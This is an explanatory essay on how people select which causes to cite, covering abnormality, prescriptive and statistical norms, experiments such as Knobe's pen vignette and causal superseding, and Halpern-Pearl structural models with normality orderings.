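# How explanations select which causes to cite: abnormality, norms and responsibility

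## Causes, background conditions and norms

Causal selection is the practice of picking out one or a few of an event's many causes as "the cause", or as the ones worth mentioning. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and a fire starts. The lightning, dry leaves and oxygen were each necessary for the fire, but people asked what caused it will name the lightning. The leaves and oxygen are background conditions, which the outcome also depended on but the explanation leaves out.

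Philosophers long saw little to study in how people pick out one condition as the cause of an event. John Stuart Mill held in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the real cause is the whole set of conditions behind the event, and that nobody has the right to call one of them alone the cause. More than a century later, David Lewis declined to theorise about how people make this choice. Psychologists began running experiments on it in earnest in the late 1980s and found that people's choices follow regular patterns. The philosopher Woodward reviews that work in *What Explains Causal Selection?* and argues that the choices often serve a sensible purpose as well.

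### Three questions about one fire

Causal relevance, actual causation and causal selection are separate questions. Causal relevance concerns which factors can make a difference to whether a forest burns, such as lightning, campfires, arson, the dampness of the leaves and oxygen. Actual causation concerns which of these factors contributed to a particular fire. If nobody lit a campfire that night, campfires are still relevant to forest fires in general, but they did not cause this one. Causal selection concerns which of the actual causes an explanation mentions.

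Livengood and Rose, in *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, distinguish relevance from actual causation with an example about two clowns, Bozo and Zobo, and a group of children who each smile if and only if a clown gives them a balloon. Either clown can make a child smile, but only Bozo gives Suzy a balloon. His gift is therefore the only one that is an actual cause of her smile, so there is no need to select between the two clowns.

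The line between actual causation and selection is easier to miss, and Woodward thinks that missing it leads people to exaggerate what norms do to causal judgment. His example is a standard one. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle; Suzy's gets there first and the bottle shatters, though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Everyone agrees that Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's did not. Woodward expects that verdict to hold however often either of them throws rocks, and whichever of them had permission to. He cites experiments with simulated collisions, unpublished when he wrote, in which the object that arrived first got ratings at the top of the scale and the other got zero, whatever the base rates (how often each event occurs in general). Ratings in cases of selection look different. The cause people prefer scores higher than its rival, but typically neither sits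 at the end of the scale. (Woodward reserves "causally relevant" for what contributed to the case at hand, so on his usage Billy's throw is not relevant at all.)

If he is right, people who name the lightning would still agree, if pressed, that the dry leaves were a cause of the fire. That is plausible, but Woodward knew of no published experiment that had asked people directly. Oxygen is a trickier example. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick reported in 1991 that when a factor is always present, people not only leave it unmentioned but do not judge it to be a cause at all. Woodward prefers dry leaves as an example of a background condition because leaves are sometimes damp.

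### The but-for test

The usual way to check whether an event was an actual cause of an outcome is the but-for test. The event passes if the outcome would not have happened without it, with other circumstances held fixed. The outcome is then said to depend counterfactually on the event, since a counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different.

Courts use the same test. Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense causation in the law* that in criminal and private law, one must usually show that the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. The court then decides "legal causation", that is, whether some later event, such as a third party's conduct, relieves the defendant of liability. Judges often say that they settle this second question by common sense, and Summers points out that psychologists call what the judges are doing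 causal selection.

The but-for test cannot select among causes, since lightning, leaves and oxygen all pass it. It also fails when an outcome has two causes and either would have been enough alone. *Causation in the Law*, legal scholar Tony Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two huntsmen who independently and simultaneously shoot and kill a third person. If either had not fired, the victim would still have died, so the test seems to imply that neither huntsman killed him. One repair is to count as a cause any necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome, which lawyers call a NESS condition. Each shot qualifies because that bullet and the surrounding circumstances, leaving out the other bullet, were enough to kill, while those circumstances alone were not.

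How the test fares depends on how the causes combine. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe a motion detector that two people, again called Suzy and Billy, trigger by walking into a room at the same moment. On one setting the detector goes off only if both are there. This is a conjunctive structure, in which the outcome needs all of the causes together. On another setting one person is enough, which makes the structure disjunctive. Write C for Suzy's entry, A for Billy's and E for the alarm, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not":

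- conjunctive: E = min(C, A)
- disjunctive: E = max(C, A)

With both people in the room, C and A are 1 and the alarm sounds on either setting. If Suzy were absent, the alarm would not sound on the conjunctive setting, where E = min(0, 1) = 0, so it depended on her. It would still sound on the disjunctive setting, where E = max(0, 1) = 1. The forest fire case has the conjunctive form and the huntsmen case has the disjunctive one.

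Ordinary speakers may care more about whether an outcome depends on an event than some theories of actual causation allow. Livengood and Rose describe a pilot study in which participants read about an election with thirteen votes and said whether the vote of one Smith supporter, Greg, was a cause of Smith's winning. In one version Smith beat Jones by six votes to five, with two for a third candidate, so each vote for Smith was decisive. In the other he won by ten to two, with one for the third candidate. Several formal theories count Greg's vote as a cause in both versions, but participants judged the two versions differently. Livengood and Rose call the result "hardly definitive", which seems fair for a pilot with two stories.

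### Three kinds of norm

The fire depends on both the lightning and the dry leaves, so dependence alone does not distinguish them. An obvious difference is that lightning strikes are rare and dry leaves are common. Most recent work starts from there, with a broad notion of normality, which covers how well an event fits what usually happens, what ought to happen, or how a thing is meant to work. This threefold division comes from Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009), and Livengood and Rose illustrate each part.

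A statistical norm is a standard of what usually happens. A lightning strike in a forest departs from it, while the presence of oxygen conforms to it. A prescriptive norm is a standard of what ought to be done, such as a moral rule, a law or an instruction. Jaywalking breaks such a norm even where everybody jaywalks, and telling the police the complete truth conforms to one even if hardly anybody does it. A norm of proper functioning is a standard of how a device or an organ is meant to work. A smoke detector that beeps when and only when there is smoke meets this standard, and a bicycle with a stuck brake does not.

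An event can break a statistical norm without anyone having done wrong, as a sunny winter in Oregon would. Yet people combine what is common and what is right when they judge what is normal. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, compared people's beliefs about the average, ideal and normal amounts of various things, such as daily hours of television. The amount people considered normal fell between the amounts they considered average and ideal. In a Gulf News article about the finding, *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe called normality "a blend of statistical and moral notions".

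When people answer a question about what is "normal", they combine what people do with what people should do, but this is probably not plain confusion. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes notes evidence that children of three to five can already tell a rule about what people should do from a description of what they do. Adults presumably can too.

It is unclear how much the blend matters for causal judgment. Icard and colleagues count an event as abnormal to the extent that it violates either a statistical or a prescriptive norm, arguing that both kinds shift causal judgments in the same direction. They leave open how people weigh the two. The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann have argued instead that the influence of each kind needs its own explanation. The television result cannot settle this disagreement because it concerns what people call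 normal, and people might still draw on two separate sets of expectations when they judge causes. Researchers have done far fewer experiments on norms of proper functioning than on the other two kinds.

### Two regularities

In a typical experiment, participants read a short written story (a vignette) and then rate how far they agree that a given event caused the outcome. Two patterns have emerged that any theory of selection has to account for.

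In conjunctive structures, people rate the more abnormal cause as more of a cause. Icard and colleagues call this abnormal inflation, and the forest fire is an example. The judgment should reverse if the frequencies did. If people struck matches all the time but oxygen was rarely present, the oxygen should seem like the cause of a fire.

In disjunctive structures, where one cause is enough to produce the effect, people instead rate the more abnormal cause as less of a cause. This finding, called abnormal deflation, is the newer and more surprising of the two. Icard and colleagues predicted it from a formal model and then found it in two studies. Suppose Billy has no permission to be in the room with the motion detector. His lack of permission should make his entry seem more of a cause if the alarm needs two people, but less of one if a single person is enough.

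Researchers describe the patterns using two different comparisons. Icard and colleagues define inflation by comparing ratings of one cause across two versions of a story. If the probability of A stays fixed and C becomes less probable, C's rating rises when the structure is conjunctive. Woodward compares two causes within a single story, where the rarer one is rated higher if the structure is conjunctive and the more common one is rated higher if it is disjunctive. The two comparisons usually agree, but a cause's rating can rise from one version to the next without exceeding the other cause's rating.

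The wording of the question also matters. Woodward reports that a forced choice between two "because" sentences gives largely the same results as the rating scale. Cheng's measure of causal power, by contrast, is how probable a factor would make the effect if no other causes were present, and it is designed not to depend on how common the factor is.

### Hart and Honoré's two criteria

Abnormality was part of the theory of causation well before the experiments. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Honoré tried to work out, from the way people ordinarily talk, which of the many conditions that pass the but-for test count as causes. They held that a cause is either an abnormal condition or a voluntary human act. They gave prime importance to two contrasts, which Thomson (1987) quotes in *Causality and Rights*: one between "what is abnormal and what is normal", the other between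 "a free deliberate human action and all other conditions".

Thomson illustrates both criteria. Oxygen is normal in a movie house, so it is a mere condition of a fire there, but if it escapes into part of a laboratory that normally has none, it becomes the cause of a fire. The second criterion concerns voluntary acts. If you secretly wire a neighbour's house so that my next sneeze will set it alight, your wiring causes the fire, not my sneeze. Hart and Honoré thought that a voluntary act intended to bring about the result counts as a cause even when it was perfectly predictable, and that it can also displace an earlier cause. In one of their examples, which Lipton (1992) repeats in *Causation Outside the Law*, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are dying, B deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down, so B's act is the cause rather than A's.

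What counts as normal also depends on who is asking. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on the drought, while a world food authority blames the government's failure to build up reserves. The peasant sees the government's policy as normal, but the authority is comparing India with other countries, so the policy stands out as abnormal. Lipton accepts that interests affect which cause people cite, but doubts that they do so by determining what counts as abnormal, because the drought and the lack of reserves would each explain the famine even if both were normal. He adds that many causes are not abnormal. For example, pneumonia is a common cause of death among old people, but it can still explain why a particular old person died.

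Lawyers have mostly attacked Hart and Honoré's method, which relied on their own sense of how people speak. Critics such as Jane Stapleton objected that this might be only how lawyers speak. Summers grants the objection and argues that experiments have since supported both principles, though in a form that needs refining. Thomson argues instead that the criteria describe only when people will say that something caused something. In the terms used above, she reads them as an account of selection that does not identify the actual causes. Suppose A throws a brick at B, misses, and hits C, who is walking towards the bus stop. The brick bounces off C and puts out B's eye. By Hart and Honoré's criteria, C's walk is not a cause, since walking to a bus stop is normal and C meant no harm, but Thomson thinks it plainly was one.

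An AI agent faces the same choice of what to mention when it writes a decision report, its own account of what it did and why for the overseer who reviews its decisions and can correct them. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the social science of explanation, Miller (2018) found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. The one or two causes that an explainer picks have to stand in for the rest.

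Researchers disagree about why people cite some causes and not others. Abnormal inflation, the tendency to rate abnormal causes as more causal, does not settle the question by itself because several rival theories predict it. One view is that people cite what departs from the normal. Another is that they cite whoever they hold responsible, so that a high causal rating for a rule-breaker is really a judgment of that person. A third is that they cite what is useful to the listener, who already knows, for example, that a fire needs oxygen.

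## The view that people cite what departs from the normal

The idea that people single out the abnormal condition as the cause began with Hart and Honoré's reflections on ordinary speech. In 1986 two pairs of psychologists connected it to experiments, and in 2009 Hitchcock and Knobe developed it into an argument for why norms of every kind should affect causal judgment. Its proponents think that selecting causes is part of causal thinking itself. They say that when something goes wrong, people imagine the normal course of events, ask whether the outcome would have been different, and name whatever had to change as the cause.

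### Abnormal conditions

Psychologists of the 1970s mostly followed Harold Kelley, who had proposed in 1967 that ordinary people look for causes much as scientists do. In his account, people who want to explain why John laughed at a comedian ask whether other people laughed too, whether John laughs at other comedians, and whether he has laughed at this one before. They take the cause to be whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not.

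Asking what an event would not have happened without turns up too many conditions. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) gives the example of a train crash. The train would not have crashed if it had been going more slowly, if it had carried a lighter load, or if one of the rails had not been bent. But it usually ran at that speed with that load and arrived safely, so people name the bent rail. *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) built a general account from such cases, the abnormal conditions focus model, in which people compare what happened with the normal case and cite the difference.

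Their experiments tested whether people use their own knowledge of what is normal in the task. In one item, participants learned that Ralph tripped over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone else trips over Linda, Ralph trips over almost all his partners, and he has nearly always tripped over her before. In a second item with the same form, Sally bought something at a supermarket. Almost everyone else buys something there, Sally buys something at almost every other supermarket, and she has nearly always bought something at this one.

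Participants answered the two items differently, although the information about what varies with what had the same form in both. They attributed Ralph's fall to something special about Ralph and something special about Linda, presumably that both are clumsy. For Sally, they chose the answer that there was nothing special about her, the supermarket or the occasion. The difference must have come from what participants already knew, namely that most shoppers buy something and most dancers do not keep tripping. These norms are purely statistical, though, and nobody in either story broke a rule.

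### Norm theory and mental undoing

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argued that people often judge whether an event is abnormal by comparing it with alternatives they think of afterwards, rather than with what they expected beforehand. People remember some of these alternatives and make up others on the spot. An event seems abnormal if alternatives come to mind easily, and normal if it mostly brings to mind events like itself.

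They give the example of a diner who sees someone at the next table wince on tasting the soup. If a second guest then stifles a cry over the same soup, the diner is not surprised, even if he did not predict it, because the second reaction reminds him of the first and the two make sense together.

An event can be less normal in this sense without being less probable. In an experiment by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, participants recommended compensation for a man badly injured in a robbery. Some read that it happened in the shop he used most often, others that he had gone to a different shop because his regular one was closed. Participants rated the chance of being shot as equally tiny in both shops, but they awarded over $100,000 more in the second case because it was easier to imagine him somewhere else.

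The best-known evidence comes from a 1982 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read about a Mr Jones, who died on his way home from work when a teenager on drugs drove a truck through a red light and hit his car. In one version, Jones had left at his regular time but taken an unusual route along the shore to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his regular route but left early to do some chores. Each version also mentioned that he sometimes made the change described in the other. Participants then wrote how his family and friends would have finished the thought "If only ...".

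Changing either the route or the time would have saved Jones, so the but-for test does not favour one over the other. But over 80% of the participants' answers that mentioned the time or the route replaced the unusual feature with the usual one. People who read about the drive along the shore wished that he had gone home the regular way, and few wished that he had left early. Kahneman and Miller conclude that people imagine an event turning out differently by removing exceptions from the story and seldom by adding them.

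The same tendency affects how people expect others to feel. Kahneman and Miller asked 138 people about two men who had each picked up a hitchhiker and been robbed. One man almost never gave lifts and the other often did, and 88% of respondents expected the first to feel more regret. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies, with 684 participants, that replicated classic experiments of this kind, which contrast exceptional with routine behaviour.

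People can wish that something had gone differently without calling it a cause, however. Few people would say that Jones's choice of road caused his death when a drugged driver had run a red light. Kahneman and Miller attribute this difference to attention. When readers are told about a grieving family, they focus on Jones, so his choices seem open to change and the driver's conduct seems like background. If they were asked how to punish the driver, they would focus on his conduct again. This explanation is plausible, but it means that people's "if only" answers depend on the question as well as on what was abnormal.

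Experiments by Wells and Gavanski link undoing to causal judgment more directly. Hilton reports that the conditions people were most likely to undo tended to be the ones they judged to be causes. Kahneman and Miller claim only that a cause must be something that could easily have been otherwise, which rules out oxygen because it is the default. A cause need not be rare, though. People "explain" odd driving by pointing out that the driver is young, elderly or female, though such drivers are not unusual. These count as explanations only because people picture a middle-aged man when they think of a driver.

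### From norms to causes in two steps

Hitchcock and Knobe used this work to explain why moral judgments and rules affect causal judgments. Their argument has two premises:

1. Norms affect which counterfactuals people treat as relevant.
2. People's causal judgments depend on the counterfactuals they treat as relevant.

It follows that norms affect people's causal judgments.

A student who has failed a test illustrates the first premise. It may well be true that she would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but she will only consider the second possibility. Hitchcock and Knobe think that norms explain much of this selectivity. When something abnormal happens, people consider what would have happened if something more normal had taken place. They are much less inclined to imagine an abnormal event in place of a normal one.

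The second premise is that people judge an event to be a cause if they consider a more normal alternative to it and find that the outcome would have been very different. If the event was normal, they may never consider an alternative, in which case they don't count the event as a cause even if the outcome depended on it. This is why people may leave oxygen out of an explanation of a forest fire even though it passes the but-for test.

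Hitchcock and Knobe support the first premise with the Jones study and similar experiments. The second is harder to establish. In its support, they note that the law uses counterfactual dependence as a test of causation and that Kahneman and Tversky thought people rely on counterfactual reasoning when they judge causes. But a court applies the but-for test to whatever conduct the claimant complains of, whether or not an alternative comes readily to mind. Legal practice therefore supports the claim that counterfactuals matter to causation, but gives less support to the claim on which the argument depends, that a causal judgment changes with how readily people think of a particular counterfactual. Someone could accept that norms govern what people wish had happened and still deny that this is why they name one cause over another. Wells and Gavanski's finding helps because it concerns the same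 conditions and both kinds of judgment, but a third factor could affect both.

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people have good reason to cite abnormal causes, because doing so directs attention to things worth changing. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times a page. An author could avoid rejection by getting a different reviewer or by writing with almost no "ands". Either would work this time, but only the first is a sensible general policy, since few reviewers have this quirk. When the abnormality is a moral wrong, people have another reason to remove it, because they would rather prevent harm by stopping bad conduct than by making someone else give up something legitimate. Hitchcock and Knobe do not claim that people have this purpose in mind when they judge causes, only that the habit of picking out abnormal events usually serves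 it.

### The professor, the assistant and the pens

*Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) reports the standard experiment on rules and causal judgment. In its vignette, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. In practice both groups take them, and the receptionist keeps emailing the professors to remind them of the rule. One Monday morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

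Each participant read the story and rated one of two statements, that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the administrative assistant did, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. With a midpoint of 4, this means participants on the whole agreed that the professor was a cause and disagreed that the assistant was.

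The story separates rules from frequencies. Both groups typically take pens, and the two people did the same thing on the same morning, but a rule forbids only the professor's act. The story implies that the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had left one, so the structure is conjunctive. Professors and assistants also differ in status, and participants might simply be readier to find fault with a professor. A later experiment by Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, which Icard and colleagues describe, makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. When the vignette allowed professors to take pens too, participants were significantly less inclined to say that Professor Smith caused the problem.

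Icard and colleagues also cite a study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong in which participants with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia made correspondingly opposed causal judgments about the people who performed the acts. The participants read the same story but held different norms.

All this fits the two-step argument. People readily imagine the professor obeying the rule, see that the receptionist would then have had a pen, and count his act as a cause. They are less likely to imagine the assistant refraining from something she was entitled to do. Critics have proposed instead that participants were expressing blame. Hitchcock and Knobe replied with stories in which somebody or something violates a norm but nobody is to blame.

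### How one person's violation affects another's rating

Participants may have given the assistant a low score because she did nothing unusual, or because the professor did something unusual. The pen vignette alone cannot separate these explanations, since the professor breaks the rule in both conditions. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) tested whether one agent's norm violation makes another agent's act seem less of a cause, an effect they call causal superseding.

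This problem is familiar to lawyers. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Causal Supersession*, opens with the 1870 case of Carter v. Towne. The defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child got it. The question is whether the relatives' conduct makes the seller less of a cause of what followed, even though it changed nothing about the sale.

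One experiment used Suzy and Billy's motion detector on its conjunctive setting. Suzy did the same thing in every version. Billy was supposed to be in the room in one condition and specifically not supposed to be there in the other. Participants judged Suzy to be significantly less of a cause when Billy was breaking the rule.

The same result appeared in a game of chance, where no one did anything wrong. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time, and he wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough. In one version the total must be greater than 2, which has a 35 in 36 chance. In the other it must be greater than 11, which has a 1 in 36 chance. In both versions Alex gets heads, rolls a 12 and wins. Participants were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin flip when the roll he needed was improbable, though the coin had even odds in both versions.

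Kominsky and colleagues explain the effect by counterfactual sufficiency, which is whether a cause would still have been enough for the outcome if other things had been different. Suzy's entry was enough to set off the alarm given that Billy was there. If Billy should not have been there, people readily imagine him staying away, in which case Suzy's entry would not have set off the alarm, so it seems less reliably sufficient. If Billy was supposed to be in the room, they have less reason to imagine him absent, and her entry seems more reliably sufficient.

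The explanation predicts a different result for disjunctive structures, such as when one person is enough to trigger the alarm. Suzy's entry would then have set it off with or without Billy, so whether he had permission should not affect her rating. The researchers found this both with the motion detector and with a version of the game in which either heads or a good roll was enough to win. It is hard to see why a general tendency to be distracted by rule-breakers would disappear when the alarm's setting changed.

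Kominsky and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that people have a fixed amount of causation to assign, so that whatever Billy gains Suzy must lose. They do so because, in earlier experiments where an outcome needed every one of several contributions, participants held each contributor fully responsible. Abnormal deflation also counts against the explanation. If breaking the rule lowers Billy's rating in the disjunctive setting, as Icard and colleagues later found, a fixed total would require Suzy's rating to rise, but in these experiments it stayed about the same.

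### Failures to act

Norms seem to matter even more when the candidate cause is an omission, a failure to do something. For almost any mishap, countless people could have prevented it but did not, and nobody would list them all as causes.

Hitchcock and Knobe discuss a factory where Lauren is supposed to oil the machines and Jane is not. Lauren forgets and a machine breaks down. It would have kept running if either woman had oiled it, so both omissions pass the but-for test, and the structure is conjunctive (the breakdown required both). In a study Knobe published in 2005, 35 people each rated two statements on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.34 for the statement that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 for the statement that Jane did.

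The difference is large, but Lauren's average is barely above the midpoint of 3. The rule mostly excluded Jane as a cause. It is also unclear which kind of norm affected the ratings. Readers will have assumed that Lauren normally oiled the machines and Jane never did, so the rule matches the usual practice, and Lauren's failure to oil them departs from both.

The result still fits norm theory well. Kahneman and Miller report that people usually find it easier to imagine an action not happening than to imagine one that was never taken. In one of their examples, Mr George missed out on $1,200 by switching shares, and Mr Paul missed out on the same sum by deciding not to switch. Of 138 respondents, 92% thought George would feel more regret. Omissions are therefore hard to undo in thought, but a duty to act may make the missing act easy to imagine. Lauren's duty makes "if only she had oiled it"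 an obvious thought, and Jane had no comparable duty. On this account, a failure to act stands out as a cause largely because somebody expected or required the act.

### Why one notion of normality

Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people use both statistical and prescriptive norms to assign each possibility a single overall degree of normality, which determines how relevant it seems. Part of their case is linguistic, since someone who calls a person "abnormal" usually doesn't mean only that the person is statistically unusual or only that the person is doing wrong.

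They also suggest how a blend might arise. People can often predict what others will do by assuming that they will choose the best option, and seeing many others choose an option gives some reassurance that it isn't bad. Each kind of norm is a rough guide to the other, so a single representation could serve both purposes fairly well. Hitchcock and Knobe compare this representation to people's scripts for familiar situations, such as a meal in a restaurant, which capture roughly what happens as well as what should happen.

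The experiments provide a different kind of support for a single notion of normality. Icard and colleagues point out that in conjunctive structures, people rate a cause higher when it violates either kind of norm, statistical or prescriptive, and rate the other cause lower. In disjunctive structures, neither kind of violation lowers the other cause's rating. One mechanism would explain these parallels more simply than two, but they do not require a single notion of normality. People might track what is common and what is right separately, and the same pattern would result as long as they used both in the same counterfactual reasoning to decide which alternatives to consider.

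### A forbidden act that everyone commits

A single degree of normality has to combine frequency with rules, and nobody has settled how. In many cases the method makes no difference, since an act that is both rare and wrong is abnormal however the two are combined. The original pen vignette doesn't help much in choosing a method either. Both groups typically take pens, so giving the rule any weight makes the professor's act the more abnormal one.

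Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby (2009) changed the story so that frequency and rule conflict. Assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors always take them even though they are not allowed to. One day a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist runs out. The assistant's act is abnormal because it is rare, and the professor's because it breaks the rule. If people gave frequency and the rule equal weight, the two acts would be about equally abnormal, and people would have little reason to cite one over the other. According to Icard and colleagues, participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, so the rule counted for more.

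That shows whether the rule or the frequency matters more in one story, but not how to weigh them in general. The receptionist's rule is clear and reasonable, and she evidently cares about it. A speed limit that every driver on a road ignores might carry less weight, and a rule that everybody has forgotten might carry none. People may also treat frequency differently once an act is wrong. Hearing that professors always do it could make the professor's act seem more normal, or make professors seem like repeat offenders.

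Kahneman and Miller found both tendencies in answers to their hitchhiker question. Most respondents expected the man who rarely gave lifts to feel more regret, but 77% expected others to criticise more severely the man who often gave them. Habit made people more likely to condemn the act and less likely to wish it undone, so it may raise or lower a causal rating depending on which reaction the rating reflects.

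The argument from useful interventions does not resolve the conflict. If the aim is to restore the usual state of affairs, in which the receptionist has enough pens, the assistant should go back to leaving them alone. If the aim is to correct the wrong, the professors should start buying their own. Hitchcock and Knobe gave these as separate reasons for targeting what is abnormal, and in this case they are reasons to stop different people. To predict which cause people will name, a theory needs a rule for weighing frequency against permission, and the one conflict case shows only which of the two had more influence there.

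## Formal models that rank causes by normality

Hitchcock and Knobe's two-step argument explains why an unusual or forbidden act tends to stand out as a cause. It does not determine how much the act should stand out, or what should change when one cause would have been enough without the other. To answer such questions, researchers have developed mathematical versions of the idea, all of which start from a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations giving the value of each variable in terms of the others. The two equations for the motion detector were small models of this kind.

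### What the equations record

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) explain the framework with a forest fire. L stands for lightning, M for a match that an arsonist drops and F for the fire, and each is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If either lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, F = min(L, M). The equals sign works like an instruction in a computer program. L and M determine F, but a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike. The modeller leaves out the causes of L and M, such as the weather and the arsonist's motives, and treats them as a fixed "context" that determines the values of L and M.

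To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for M with M = 0 and solves the remaining equations. Philosophers and computer scientists call this an intervention. If lightning did strike, the forest still burns under the "max" equation but survives under the "min" equation. A model therefore determines the answer to every counterfactual question about its variables, but not what caused a particular fire, since F = max(L, M) would be just as true in a forest that had never burned.

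Halpern and Hitchcock regard the equations as objective, because one could in principle check them by intervening. The choice of variables, however, is partly up to the modeller. After a traffic accident, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist may blame the pub near the highway where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist may blame the driver's recent breakup. Each could be right, given a model that includes the relevant variable.

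### The Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause

In 2005 Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, published a definition of actual causation based on it. They wanted to keep the core of the but-for test but fix its failure in cases where either of two causes would have been enough. Under their definition, the outcome must depend on the cause in the actual circumstances or in suitably altered ones.

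In their notation, [X ← x, W ← w] φ means that φ would be true if one intervened to set X to x and W to w, and ¬φ means that φ is false. X and W can each stand for several variables. The event X = x is an actual cause of φ, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
- **AC2.** The model's variables divide into two sets, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ and w such that:
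  - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been different, and W had the values w, the outcome would not have occurred.
  - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the values that Z actually had. If X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs, however many of the changes to W one makes and however many members of Z one holds at their actual values.
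- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

AC3 removes padding. Without it, "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of the fire whenever dropping a match did.

Suppose that lightning strikes and the arsonist drops a match, and either is enough to start the fire. To show that the lightning is a cause, we put M in W and set M to 0. There is then no fire without lightning, which satisfies (a), and there is a fire with lightning, which satisfies (b). The same reasoning applies to the match, so the definition, unlike the but-for test, counts both as causes.

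Condition (b) handles cases like Suzy and Billy's, in which both throw rocks at a bottle and hers arrives first. In a model with only the two throws and the shattering, the throws play the same role, so both count as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a variable for each rock that represents whether it hits the intact bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and hers does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

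Suzy's throw now passes because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered if and only if she threw. Billy's throw fails. The shattering depends on his throw only if we suppose that Suzy does not throw. Condition (b) then requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, even if we hold fixed the fact that his rock never hit it. But if neither rock hits the bottle, it does not shatter.

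This verdict depends on including the right variables. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this to a murder trial, where a lawyer who wants to show that one gunman rather than another fired the fatal shot has to produce evidence that would differ between the two, such as which side the bullet entered from.

The Halpern-Pearl definition has several versions. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proposes a stricter one, which allows the modeller to hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. If lightning and a match both occur and either would have been enough to start a fire, the cause under this version is the two together, and each is only part of it. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any such definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that one is useful.

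### Cases with the same equations and different causes

A bodyguard puts an antidote in his client's coffee. An assassin had planned to poison the coffee but changed his mind, so there was no poison to neutralise, and the client survives. Few people would say that the antidote caused his survival. Yet the client survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, so the case has the same "max" equation as the fire. The definition counts the antidote as a cause because, if the coffee had contained poison, the client's life would have depended on the antidote. Any definition that uses only the equations must treat the antidote and the lightning alike. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism.

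They describe a related problem, in which people agree about every counterfactual but disagree about the cause. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. Some philosophers deny that an omission can ever be a cause. Others accept that the neighbour's omission caused the flowers to die, and Sarah McGrath holds that whether it did depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. The equations alone cannot settle the disagreement, because all these philosophers could accept the same ones.

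### A normality ordering over worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to add a second ingredient to the model, a normality ordering. A "world" here is just an assignment of a value to each variable in the model, and the ordering ranks some worlds as more normal than others. The ordering leaves the counterfactuals alone, because the equations still determine those. It affects the verdicts in two ways:

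1. **It excludes some worlds.** In condition AC2(a), the imagined world in which the outcome fails to occur must be at least as normal as the actual world.
2. **It grades the causes that remain.** A world that satisfies AC2(a) is a "witness" for the cause. The more normal a cause's best witness is, the more willing people should be to name it.

The antidote no longer counts as a cause, because its only witness is a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee, and that world is less normal than the actual one.

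Suppose a fire needs both lightning and oxygen, and that lightning is normally absent while oxygen is normally present. The same reasoning then excludes oxygen as a cause.

| World | Lightning | Oxygen | Fire | Normality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes | one unusual feature |
| Witness for lightning | no | yes | no | nothing unusual |
| Witness for oxygen | yes | no | no | two unusual features |

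Lightning is a cause with an excellent witness because the world without it is more normal than the actual one. Oxygen is not a cause at all, since the world without it is less normal than the actual one and so cannot serve as a witness. In the laboratory case, where oxygen is normally absent, removing it would make the world more normal, so oxygen would count as a cause.

Dry leaves are a harder case. If the modeller treats dry as the normal condition, the leaves, like oxygen, don't count as a cause, although Woodward expects people to agree, when pressed, that they were one. If the modeller treats dry and damp as equally normal, the world with damp leaves is as normal as the actual one, so it can serve as a witness, and the leaves count as a cause that ranks below the lightning. The second result seems better, but the modeller has to decide how often leaves must be damp before dampness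 stops being abnormal.

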